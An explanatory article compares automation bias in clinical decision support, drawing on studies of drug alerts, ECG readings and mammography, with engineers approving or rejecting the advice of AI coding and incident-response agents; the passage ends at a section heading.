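# What errors in clinical decision support teach engineers who act on AI agents' advice

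## How clinical software and AI agents advise their users

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice about a particular patient. It compares the patient's record (age, diagnoses, test results, current drugs) with a store of medical knowledge and shows the clinician the result. Researchers built the first programs in the 1970s. These were slow, unconnected to other hospital systems and seldom used outside universities (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, 2020). Today most run inside the electronic health record. Much more recently, software engineers have begun to get advice in a similar way from AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step work with tools such as a command line and a code editor. The agent proposes an action or a conclusion, and an engineer accepts or refuses it. In both settings the advice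 is sometimes wrong, and the person who receives it rarely has time to check all of it.

### The forms of clinical advice

Drug warnings, which appear when a clinician enters a prescription, are among the most widespread kinds of decision support. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists alerts for allergies, drug interactions, unsuitable doses, relevant laboratory results, and orders that seem meant for a different patient. Most of these alerts use if-then rules written by experts. Sutton and colleagues contrast such rules with systems that learn patterns from data, whose reasoning is much harder for a clinician to follow.

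An electrocardiograph, which traces the heart's electrical activity, can print a suggested reading beside the trace, and imaging programs mark suspicious areas on a scan. Risk scores combine many measurements into one grade. NHS England's *Supporting clinical decisions with health information technology* describes a hospital trust where staff enter a patient's observations and the screen flags a low, medium or high risk of deterioration. Another trust's system raises an alert when the observations meet the criteria for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and guides the clinician through tests and the choice of antibiotic.

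Diagnostic programs are the most ambitious kind of clinical decision support. The older ones take a list of findings and return a list of possible diseases. Sutton and colleagues describe a randomised trial of one of these, DXplain, with 87 trainee family doctors. Those with the program reached 84% accuracy on a diagnostic test, compared with 74% for those without it. A language model can do the same job from an ordinary written description of the case, and it returns its suggestions in fluent prose, with reasons.

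### From order to alert to response

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, comes to the clinic with an infection, and the physician orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. The software checks the order against the patient's current drugs and finds a rule for this pair. According to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, order-entry software normally flags the combination because patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed. The university's Brian Strom counts it among the very few drug interactions that research has shown to matter, and PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the bleeding risk as severe.

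An interruptive alert stops the physician's work until he or she answers it. Some hospitals would show the same text as a passive notice, which the physician can leave unanswered. Physicians usually respond to an interruptive alert by prescribing something else or by overriding it, which means going ahead despite the alert. Adrienne Feldstein, David Smith and colleagues studied alerts of this kind for five drugs that interact with warfarin. The summary *Electronic medication alerts reduce inappropriate prescribing of warfarin with interacting drugs* reports that orders for those drugs fell from 3,294 to 2,804 per 10,000 warfarin patients, a drop of 15%. Most of the interacting orders therefore continued, but they were not necessarily mistakes, because all five drugs remain acceptable for some patients on warfarin.

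Many systems ask physicians why they are overriding an alert before letting the order through. The systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* gathered these reasons from 23 studies. For drug interaction alerts, physicians commonly said that they would monitor the patient, that they would adjust the dose, or that the patient had tolerated the combination before. At the hospital in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, physicians said they would monitor the patient "as recommended" in 33.0% of overrides and adjust the dose "as recommended" in 27.1%. So in about 60% of recorded overrides, the physician said they would follow part of the alert's advice. The reason alone does not show whether the monitoring took place.

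### From alarm to merged change

For engineers, the counterpart to clinical software is an AI agent that helps during outages, such as AWS Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent), sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Suppose an alarm goes off because customers of an online shop are waiting too long at checkout. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, the agent determines within seconds whether the alarm belongs to an investigation already under way. If not, it opens a new one, goes through measurements, logs and recent code releases, names a root cause and offers a plan to limit the damage. If the cause is, as in one of AWS's examples, a recent release that uses the shop's database inefficiently and has made it refuse requests above its limit, the agent recommends returning to the previous version. It shows the engineer the exact operation, the system it will affect and the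 steps for undoing it, and nothing runs until the engineer approves.

After service recovers, the faulty code still needs repair, and the engineer gives that job to a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code. In plan mode, the agent reads files, explores the project and writes a plan, and it normally doesn't edit the source code until the engineer approves the plan. The engineer then has three main options: approve the plan and let the agent work without routine questions, approve it but review each edit, or send the agent back to planning.

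An engineer who has chosen to review each step gets permission prompts, which are the agent's requests for approval before it takes a single action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the prompts come before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. Products differ in which actions need approval. OpenAI's agent Codex, in its usual preset, edits files and runs commands freely inside the working folder. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or to run commands that use the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

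The finished repair is a code change that the engineer can read line by line. It goes to the team as a pull request, a set of changes that colleagues review before merging it into the main code. A second AI system may review it too. Copilot, the assistant from the code-hosting company GitHub, usually completes a review in under 30 seconds and comments on particular lines, often with a replacement that the engineer can apply in a few clicks. By default, GitHub does not count this review towards the approvals that a team requires. An engineer who disagrees with a comment can mark it as resolved and, since August 2026, can also give a reason (GitHub, 2026). This closely resembles the override reason in a hospital.

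Permission prompts have become rarer. Interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode by default, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Codex offers a similar reviewer as an option. An engineer who works this way still receives plans, code changes and diagnoses, but sees few of the individual commands.

### Five outcomes

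Advice can be right or wrong, and the user can follow it or reject it, which gives four outcomes. A fifth occurs when there is a real problem and the software gives no advice.

| Outcome | Prescribing | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | The physician chooses an antibiotic that does not interact with warfarin | The engineer approves a return to the previous version, which ends the outage |
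| Right advice, rejected | The physician overrides the alert and arranges no monitoring | The engineer dismisses a review comment about a real bug and merges |
| Wrong advice, followed | The physician withholds the best drug because of an allergy that the patient does not have | The engineer approves a command that deletes live data |
| Wrong advice, rejected | The physician overrides the alert about the false allergy | The engineer refuses the command |
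| No advice, real problem | The rules lack a dangerous interaction, and the physician prescribes both drugs | The review passes over a security flaw, and the engineer merges |

Following wrong advice is a commission error, and missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an omission error. A physician who would have missed a drug interaction even without the software has made a mistake, but the software did not cause it. To show that wrong advice or a missing alert misled anyone, a researcher therefore has to compare people who had the system with people who did not.

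Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. This habit of mind can cause both commission and omission errors. An observer can count those errors, but they do not prove that automation bias caused them. A physician may carefully weigh a system's mistaken reading of a heart trace and still agree with it because the trace is ambiguous.

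Under this scheme, an override is appropriate when the alert did not apply to the case, as with the false allergy, and inappropriate when it did. The override rate, the share of alerts that users override, counts both kinds. The approval rate, the share of permission prompts that users approve, likewise counts approvals of harmless commands together with commission errors. To separate them, someone has to review each case and judge the decision by what could have been known at the time. The outcome is a poor guide, since a patient can take both drugs and by luck never bleed.

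### Objecting and proposing

A drug alert warns against something the clinician has already decided to do, whereas a permission prompt is a request to approve something the agent has chosen to do. A physician who dismisses the alert is trusting his or her own judgement over the software's, while an engineer who approves the prompt is trusting the software's choice, but both responses take a click and let the work carry on.

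Physicians at the hospital with the 60% figure overrode 92% of their interaction alerts, and users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, by Anthropic's own count in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't show why people responded as they did. The physicians may have been stubborn and the Claude Code users too trusting, but both groups could also have been acting in haste, or sensibly, if most of the alerts were irrelevant and most of the commands harmless.

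Clinical software and AI agents both object to users' decisions and propose decisions of their own. A computer's reading of a scan and a language model's diagnosis are proposals, and a clinician who accepts them without looking further is in much the same position as an engineer who approves an agent's command. They are therefore better clinical models for the permission prompt than the drug alert is. The drug alert closely resembles a review comment on code that the engineer wrote. The resemblance is weaker if an agent wrote the code, because the engineer then has to choose between two pieces of software and has no decision of his or her own to defend. That situation is becoming common. GitHub's August 2026 update extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests that bots submit.

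### What decision support achieves on average

These errors would matter little if hospitals could easily do without the software, so it helps to know how much the software improves care. The broadest estimate comes from *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, a meta-analysis by Kwan, Lo and colleagues in the medical journal *BMJ* (2020). It pooled 122 controlled trials, most of them randomised, from 108 studies with 1,203,053 patients and 10,790 clinicians. In each trial, some clinicians received on-screen advice in their usual record system while others gave usual care, and the outcome was the percentage of patients who received the care that the software recommended.

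Decision support raised the percentage of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the median control group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so the software would raise the figure to about 45%, and more than half of patients would still not receive it. Prescribing improved by 4.4 points, vaccination by 5.9, test ordering by 6.8 and documentation by 7.1. Even when Kwan and colleagues counted only the largest improvement from each trial, the average gain was only 8.5 points.

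Results varied widely around the average. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 points or more, and one reported a gain of 62. An estimated 76% of the variation between trials was beyond what chance would produce (the I² statistic). Kwan and colleagues looked for features that explained this variation. Systems that made clinicians acknowledge the advice and record a reason for departing from it gained 4.8 points more than others, and systems that let clinicians carry out the recommended action on the spot gained 4.4 points more. Both figures come from comparing different trials in different hospitals, and neither feature remained in the final statistical model. Trials in children's care and trials that started from a low level of recommended care showed larger gains, but accounting for them left the variation almost unchanged. A hospital that installs a new alert therefore has good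 reason to expect some improvement, but very little basis for predicting how much.

These numbers are limited as evidence about errors for two reasons. First, the outcome measures agreement with the software, so a recommendation that was wrong for a particular patient would count as a success if the physician followed it. Second, the meta-analysis excluded specialised diagnostic systems, such as those for medical imaging, and all studies of simulated patients. Its average therefore describes reminders and alerts in the health record and cannot be applied to scan readings or language-model diagnoses, which most resemble an AI agent's proposals.

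Effects on patients' health are smaller still. In the thirty trials that reported clinical endpoints, such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, the median improvement was 0.3 points, with the middle half of results between −0.7 and 1.9. For drug safety, the AHRQ reviewers found moderate evidence that order entry with decision support reduces medication errors and low-strength evidence that it prevents injuries from drugs. The unintended effects they found included overdependence on alerts. The reviewers could not work out the net benefit because the estimates of benefit and harm come from different studies in different settings.

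## When clinicians follow wrong advice

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured the benefit and the harm of drug alerts in the same people by giving them correct advice on some cases, wrong advice on others and none on the rest. Participants could catch the software's mistakes because they had a reference to check each alert against and had been warned to use it.

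### Right alerts, wrong alerts and no alerts

One hundred and twenty students in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities each worked through nine invented cases. Each case had a short patient history and a list of drugs to prescribe in a simulated ordering system. Exactly one drug on each list was unsafe for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine prescribing errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

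In three of the nine cases, the software worked properly, showing an alert only when the student entered the unsafe drug. In another three, it showed no alert for the unsafe drug and a false alert for a safe one. In the remaining three, it made no checks, and the students knew this. Cases were assigned to the three versions of the software at random.

Students could easily check an alert because each one linked to the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard drug reference, which they could also open from the ordering screen. Lyell and colleagues told them beforehand that the alerts were very accurate but had occasionally been wrong, and that they should always double-check and follow the handbook if the two disagreed. Students could accept an alert by removing the drug or override it by giving a reason.

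| | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Without support, the students missed about half of the unsafe drugs, and correct alerts prevented most of those misses. With incorrect support, they did worse than with none, missing 29 percentage points more of the unsafe drugs (omission errors) and withholding the drug with the false alert in 64% of cases (commission errors). Students rarely withheld a safe drug when the software made no checks, so the false alert accounts for about 57 of those 64 percentage points.

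Lyell and colleagues expected wrong decision support to mislead students more often when they were interrupted or had complex cases. In some cases a dose calculation interrupted the student, and in others the student had 17 pieces of information to weigh instead of six and eight drugs to prescribe instead of three. Neither change made a significant difference to how often wrong support misled the students. This is only weak evidence that the same would hold on a busy ward. Half-finished orders stayed on the screen, so an interrupted student could easily resume. The complex cases were also hardly any harder, since students without support missed 48.3% of the unsafe drugs in them, compared with 45.8% in the simple cases.

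### How often the software can fail before it does harm

From the table one can work out how often the software could fail before these students would do better without it. Adding the two kinds of error gives 56.5 errors per 100 cases without support, 13.6 with correct support and 142.1 with incorrect support (a single case can contain both errors). If the software fails in a share *p* of cases, the expected number of errors per 100 cases is

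13.6 × (1 − *p*) + 142.1 × *p*

This equals 56.5 when *p* = (56.5 − 13.6) / (142.1 − 13.6) = 0.33. Support therefore stops helping once it is wrong in about a third of cases.

That answer gives equal weight to a missed danger and a needlessly withheld drug. If only missed dangers count, the break-even point rises to (49.1 − 8.3) / (77.8 − 8.3), or about 59%. It is about 51% if a missed danger is five times as bad as a withheld drug, and about 4% if only withheld drugs count. Even 4% may be too high, because the small advantage of correct support on this measure (5.3% against 7.4%) could easily be chance.

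The calculation also assumes that students would react to each alert in the same way however often the software failed. In the experiment, it failed in half of the cases where it offered support. If it failed in only one case in a hundred, people would have more reason to trust it and might follow a larger share of its mistakes.

Another assumption, that every case contained an unsafe drug, matters more outside the laboratory. In ordinary prescribing most lists contain none, so correct alerts have less to catch, while a false alert can still deprive a patient of a useful drug. If only one case in ten contained an unsafe drug, each failure still produced a false alert, and both kinds of error counted equally, the break-even point would drop from 33% to about 9%. Engineers are in a similar position if most of the changes an AI reviewer checks are sound. They cannot apply the 33% figure to their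 own tools, but they could repeat the calculation if they measured how often people err without advice, with right advice and with wrong advice.

### Readings beside the trace and the scan

In *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) screened 13,821 papers and kept 74, including 30 from health care and 26 from aviation. Only four of the health-care experiments were similar enough to pool. In these four, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by a relative 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Clinicians made wrong decisions 42% of the time without the advice and 54% of the time with it. The interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treats several decisions by one clinician as if they came from different people.

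Three of the four experiments concerned computer readings of electrocardiograms. Tsai and colleagues (2003) had thirty physicians interpret traces with and without the computer's reading. By Goddard's count, physicians made 93 errors in 180 interpretations when they saw a wrong reading and 78 in 180 when they saw no reading, a difference that could be due to chance. But about two thirds of the wrong answers matched the computer's mistake when the physicians had seen it, compared with only about a third when they had not. The computer's mistakes had largely replaced mistakes the physicians would have made on their own, so comparing only the number of errors would have missed most of the effect.

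A few figures also come from ordinary practice. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (2019) uses Swedish primary care records for 988 patients in whom software had reported one of these two abnormal heart rhythms. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of those 89 readings (40%) uncorrected, and 12 patients received drugs against blood clots that they did not need. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites another study in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of false readings of atrial fibrillation. These records show that wrong readings affect treatment in real clinics, but without a comparison group they cannot show how many of the doctors would have misread the trace unaided.

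Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system but the researchers had written themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) includes the experiment in a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

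| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were right. Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the very experienced radiologists then graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. The gap between the two columns combines the help that radiologists got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, because Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading. Sánchez thinks the result needs confirming, since the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than a product in clinical use should be.

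### When clinicians have already given an answer

Researchers can also record each clinician's answer before and after the advice appears, and count how often a right answer becomes a wrong one. Goddard found four earlier studies with such counts, with rates from 6% to 11% of all cases. The programs in these studies usually corrected more answers than they made wrong. In one study from 1999, physicians changed a wrong diagnosis to the correct one after consulting the program in 12% of cases, and did the reverse in 6%.

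Goddard ran an experiment with 26 general practitioners in the British health service. For each of 20 cases, the doctors wrote a prescription, saw a simulated program's recommendation, and could then change their prescription. By design, 30% of the recommendations were wrong. The doctors got 262 of their 520 prescriptions right before the advice (50.4%) and 303 after it (58.3%). They changed a wrong prescription to a right one 68 times, and a right prescription to a wrong one 27 times.

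Those 27 changes are 5.2% of all decisions, or 17.3% of the 156 wrong recommendations. Even the larger percentage understates the influence of the advice, because a doctor who was already wrong had no right answer to lose. If the doctors' first answers were right about half the time on these 156 cases, as they were overall, wrong advice overturned 27 of roughly 79 right answers, or 34%. On the same assumption, right advice corrected 68 of roughly 181 wrong answers, or 38%. These rates are so close that the doctors seem to have had almost no ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Goddard's own test gave a consistent result. Of the changes that affected correctness, 28% were for the worse, about what one would expect if the doctors had chosen at random which advice to follow when 30% of it was wrong.

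The sample was small and self-selected. A mailing company sent invitations to about 3,000 doctors, and only 23 clicked through to the study's website. Marking the answers also required judgement, since several prescriptions may be reasonable for one patient.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to pathology, using advice from a working AI model instead of invented advice. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with the model's estimate on screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The model was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

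By one measure, an estimate was correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for a common form of DNA sequencing. In 560 assessments, the experts changed a correct estimate to an incorrect one 38 times (about 7%) after seeing a wrong prediction. They changed an incorrect estimate to a correct one 29 times, so by this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good. But the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

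Part of that 7% may have nothing to do with the AI. All 28 experts judged alone first and with the model second, and no group judged twice without it. Pathologists vary widely on this task, and an expert who first estimated 24% could estimate 27% two weeks later even without the model.

The experts gave up a right answer 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown. Time pressure seemed to make their errors larger in those cases, with an average error of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to be confident of the difference. Across all the images, the experts moved significantly closer to the model's number under time pressure.

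### Why the rates differ so widely

Someone who read only the headline figures could conclude that wrong advice misleads clinicians 7% of the time or 64% of the time.

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Own answer recorded first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | Half of supported cases | No | Students withheld 64% of drugs with a false alert |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 suggestions | No | Radiologists misgraded 55% to 80% of mammograms with a wrong suggestion |
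| Swedish records | 9% of positive readings | No | Doctors left 40% of false readings uncorrected |
| Goddard | 30% of recommendations | Yes, just before | Doctors gave up a right answer in 5% of all decisions |
| Rosbach and colleagues | About half of predictions had large errors | Yes, two weeks before | Experts gave up a right answer in 7% of all assessments |

Much of this spread comes from different denominators. The low figures are shares of all decisions, including the many in which the advice was right, while the high figures are shares of only those in which it was wrong. Goddard's 27 changes can be reported as 5%, 17% or about 34%, depending on the denominator. The 34% is the relevant kind of figure for an engineer who wants to know how risky a particular wrong diagnosis from an agent is, and the 5% is relevant for a manager who wants to know how many bad decisions a tool will add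 in a month.

Even on the same measure, Lyell and colleagues' students followed far more wrong advice than Goddard's doctors did. The doctors had already written down an answer, and changing it meant admitting a mistake, if only to themselves. The students saw the alert before they had decided. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so they don't establish whether asking for an answer first protects people. But most engineers who use an agent are in the students' position, because they see the agent's root cause or plan before they have formed their own view.

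The students also had little to lose by following wrong advice. Lyell and colleagues had told them to deal with any error they found by leaving the drug out, and in a simulation no patient goes without treatment. A ward doctor who withholds a necessary drug may have to justify it. Real stakes may well reduce the problem, but the Swedish records show that they do not remove it.

In the experiments that compared experience levels, more experienced clinicians were less influenced by the advice, though no group was immune. The inexperienced radiologists did much worse than the very experienced ones. General practitioners with more years in practice changed their answers less often, although the difference in harmful changes alone could have been due to chance. On Rosbach and colleagues' scale of reliance, where 0 means ignoring the model's number and 1 means adopting it, the average was about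 0.5, and experts with over 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five.

However, PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in a patient-safety magazine, warns that familiarity with a technology can dull people's attention to its errors. Goddard's review includes an experiment in which users monitored a system less well as they got to know it. A senior engineer who has used one coding agent every day for a year has both professional experience and familiarity with the tool, and the evidence doesn't show their combined effect.

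The share of wrong advice is the hardest factor to judge. Studies in Goddard's review suggest that people grow complacent with systems that are highly but not perfectly reliable, and Lyell and colleagues likewise warn that more accurate software leaves its users less able to notice when it fails. If so, experiments in which 30% to 50% of the advice is wrong understate how often people would follow wrong advice when it is rare. The studies in the table don't show whether this is true, because no two of them differed only in the share of wrong advice. Even if a rarer mistake misleads a larger share of the people who see it, it can do less harm in total because fewer people see it.

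### Why people follow wrong advice

PSQH lists three causes that psychologists have proposed: people prefer the option that takes the least thought, they believe the machine is more likely to be right than they are, and they put in less effort when they share the work with a machine. If reduced effort is the problem, users who check less should follow wrong advice more often. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments outside medicine in which people who looked up more of the relevant information did make fewer commission errors.

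Their own results fit this account poorly. The dose calculation that interrupted some of the students appeared only after a student had opened the drug information. In the interrupted case with incorrect support, it appeared for 116 of the 120 students, so nearly all of them had looked something up, compared with 84 in the equivalent case without support. Of those 116, 69 still withheld the safe drug and 92 missed the unsafe one. Some may have opened the entry for a different drug or only glanced at it, but a simple failure to check cannot be the main reason for these errors. It also cannot explain much of what happened with heart traces and mammograms, where the evidence was in front of the physician from the start.

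Another possibility is that people check without taking in what they see. Lyell and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and cite laboratory studies of automated systems in which some participants opened all the information they needed but still followed the wrong advice. Students see the alert before they read the handbook, and a student who expects to find a danger there can mistake an ordinary caution for confirmation of it. That would explain the 69 students. However, some students who overrode false alerts said the handbook listed no such interaction, so checking worked for those who read it with an open mind. Researchers would need to record what people read, and for how long, to distinguish careless reading from careful but biased reading.

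Goddard's experiment gives some support to the idea that clinicians defer to a system that seems superior. Doctors who said they trusted the simulated program changed more of their answers than those who distrusted it, though their trust in decision support in general made no difference. They were also less sure of the answers they changed (an average of 3.8 on a six-point confidence scale) than of those they kept (4.5). But doctors sometimes follow advice from a program they don't trust. Four doctors called the program unreliable, and all four still changed some answers on its advice, two of them from right to wrong. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

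Deferring to advice that is sometimes wrong can be reasonable. Goddard's doctors were right about half the time on their own, and the program was right 70% of the time. They would have scored 70% by copying every recommendation, but using their judgement they scored 58%. On these cases they relied on the program too little, even though it misled them 27 times. People who know less than their adviser and cannot tell good advice from bad do best to accept the advice, including the occasional error. Lyell and colleagues' students do not have this defence, because they could find out which alerts were false and were instructed to do so. Whether an engineer has it depends largely on how much work it takes to check what the agent proposes.

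The pathology experiment adds another cause, anchoring, which can affect even careful experts who don't trust the AI blindly. Anchoring happens when a number that people have seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the final estimate is a weighted average of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The expert's estimate received a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44, while under the countdown the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. If an expert correctly puts the tumour cells at 20% and then sees a prediction of 40%, the overall weights give a final estimate of about 29% (leaving out the model's constant term). The expert has then rejected more than half of the AI's suggested change but still crossed the 25% line into error.

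Averaging one's own estimate with the model's is often sensible. The average of two independent estimates tends to be more accurate than either one, which is presumably why the experts' overall accuracy improved. But they also moved towards the model when it was badly wrong, though less far. An engineer who asks an agent how long a database migration will take, or how much memory a service needs, could likewise shift towards a wrong estimate. An engineer can't compromise between approving and refusing a command, so any averaging has to happen earlier, when the engineer judges how likely the command is to be safe.

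The experiment that is hardest to explain by poor checking is one of the four that Goddard pooled. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, showed 105 trainee physicians the same heart trace and gave about half of them a wrong computer reading of it. The reading had no effect on how the trainees interpreted the trace, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Even among trainees who had themselves concluded that the heart was short of blood, the figures were 54% and 25%.

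These trainees had examined the evidence and mostly interpreted it as their colleagues did. The computer's reading seems to have acted as a second opinion, making them readier to act on their own conclusion. The finding needs repeating, because it rests on one trace and a subgroup comparison that barely reaches statistical significance. If it holds, asking engineers whether they agree with an agent's diagnosis will miss part of its influence. An engineer could read the logs exactly as a colleague would and still choose a more drastic repair, because the agent's diagnosis seemed to be independent confirmation.

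## When people miss what the system did not flag

People draw confidence from what software displays and also from where it displays nothing. A radiologist who sees no mark on part of a scan, or an engineer who sees no comment on part of a code change, may conclude that the part is sound. That would explain why the students in Lyell and colleagues' study missed more unsafe drugs when the software failed to flag them than when the students knew it was making no checks.

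### How a missing mark becomes an all-clear

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a scan. Radiologists look where the marks are because marks stand out and each one needs a decision. Once they have dealt with every mark, the scan feels finished. The unmarked areas may have received less attention than they would have without the software, yet radiologists have reason to feel surer about them because the software has supposedly checked them too.

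In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) describe two ways a radiologist can miss a cancer that the software did not mark. The radiologist may stop searching early and never see the abnormality. Or the radiologist may see it, be unsure what it is, and decide it is harmless because the software did not mark it. Searching more thoroughly would not help in the second case, because the radiologist has already seen the abnormality.

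Readers are often right to treat a missing mark as evidence that a patient doesn't have cancer. The software in this study, R2 ImageChecker, put about two marks on an average case, so most healthy women's scans had marks too. In an earlier trial of the software, a third of the cases were cancers. Calculated from Alberdi and colleagues' counts, the share was about 37% among cases with marks and about 15% among cases without any. A mark therefore raised the probability of cancer only slightly, while the absence of marks roughly halved it. The danger comes when readers rely just as much on a missing mark in cases where the software does worse.

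Users cannot see why software left a place unmarked. It may have detected something that scored just below the display threshold, or it may lack the information to recognise the problem. Both cases look the same on the screen as a clean result.

### Cancers without a mark

Alberdi and colleagues studied how often mammogram readers err when the software does. They gave 20 British readers, who had all taken part in the earlier trial, 60 cases with the software's marks. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the researchers had deliberately included many cancers that the software missed. It had marked 10 correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11, and marked nothing on 9. The readers did so badly that the researchers recruited 19 others to judge the same cases without the software.

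| Type of case | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Experienced readers judged six of these cancers undetectable on the scans. When the researchers excluded those six, the figures for unmarked cancers rose to 33% with the software and 54% without it.

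The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the table suggests that the groups differed. Readers with the software sent fewer women of every kind for further tests, including 9 points fewer of those whose cancers the software had marked correctly. Correct marks should not make readers worse, so this gap may reflect chance or more cautious readers in the other group. Subtracting it leaves a gap of 16 points on the unmarked cancers, or 12 without the six doubtful ones. The effect is probably real but smaller than the headline figures.

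The researchers had told the readers to examine each scan as usual before looking at the software's output, but no one enforced this. The readers also did not reliably notice how often the software failed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same share of cancers as in the earlier trial, though it had missed about twice that share. Five found its marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

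The earlier trial avoids the problem of unequal groups, because each of its 50 readers judged all 180 cases both with and without the software. On average, the software made no significant difference. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data and found opposite effects in two groups of readers. With the software, the 44 less discriminating readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. The six most discriminating readers detected 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult ones, most of which the software had failed to mark correctly. The second figure comes from only 90 pairs of decisions, and the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the most skilled people are safe from omission errors.

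### Where readers look

A more recent experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a commercial AI system from the company Lunit and recorded eye movements. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and the same cases with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, or from ten cancers to five or six.

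The readers' eyes also settled on these scans slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But a 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the detections, and the rate does not show whether a reader's eyes reached the cancer. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

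A general shift towards fewer recalls could also explain this result. In the second round, readers were less inclined to call women back both when the AI had missed a cancer and when it had raised a false alarm. On healthy women's scans that the AI had wrongly marked, the median share of correct decisions rose from 21% to 39%. The design cannot rule out such a shift, because every reader worked without AI first. Sánchez treats the study as a signal that needs confirming, since it had few readers and far more AI errors than ordinary screening would.

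The same shift in attention can help when the marks are right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. These systems help by directing attention, so a designer can't simply remove the shift and keep the benefit.

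### How much a live system can leave unflagged

Experimenters choose how often their software fails, so their studies don't show how many problems a system misses in ordinary use. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, before anyone outside Epic had evaluated it. Sánchez describes a 2021 validation by Wong and colleagues that covered 38,455 hospital stays. The area under the curve was 0.63, meaning the model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

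These figures imply that about 7% of all patients had sepsis, as did about 5% of those without an alert. The lack of an alert was therefore very little reassurance. A nurse on the ward would have found this hard to notice, because about 95% of patients without an alert did not have sepsis. When a problem is rare, people tend to overrate a system if they judge it by how often it is right when it raises no alert.

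Wong and colleagues did not measure whether clinicians relied on the absence of an alert. Some may have diagnosed sepsis promptly without one, so an omission error was possible in each of the missed two thirds but did not necessarily occur.

### Code review with a list already in hand

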